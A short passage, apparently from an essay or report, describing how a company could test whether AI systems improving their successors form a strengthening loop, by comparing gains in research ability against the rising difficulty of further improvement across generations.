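To test for a loop, the company would also have to find out how much harder improvement had become. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, stress that a more capable agent isn't necessarily better at producing further improvements, and that a fixed method of improvement can produce a series of better agents. The company could have several generations of AI work on the same starting model, then have a single generation work on several starting models. The first comparison would show how much each generation adds to research ability, and the second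 would show how much harder each new model is to improve than the last. If the added ability outweighs the added difficulty, the loop is gaining strength across the generations tested. Ord would also look at how the balance changes from one generation to the next.
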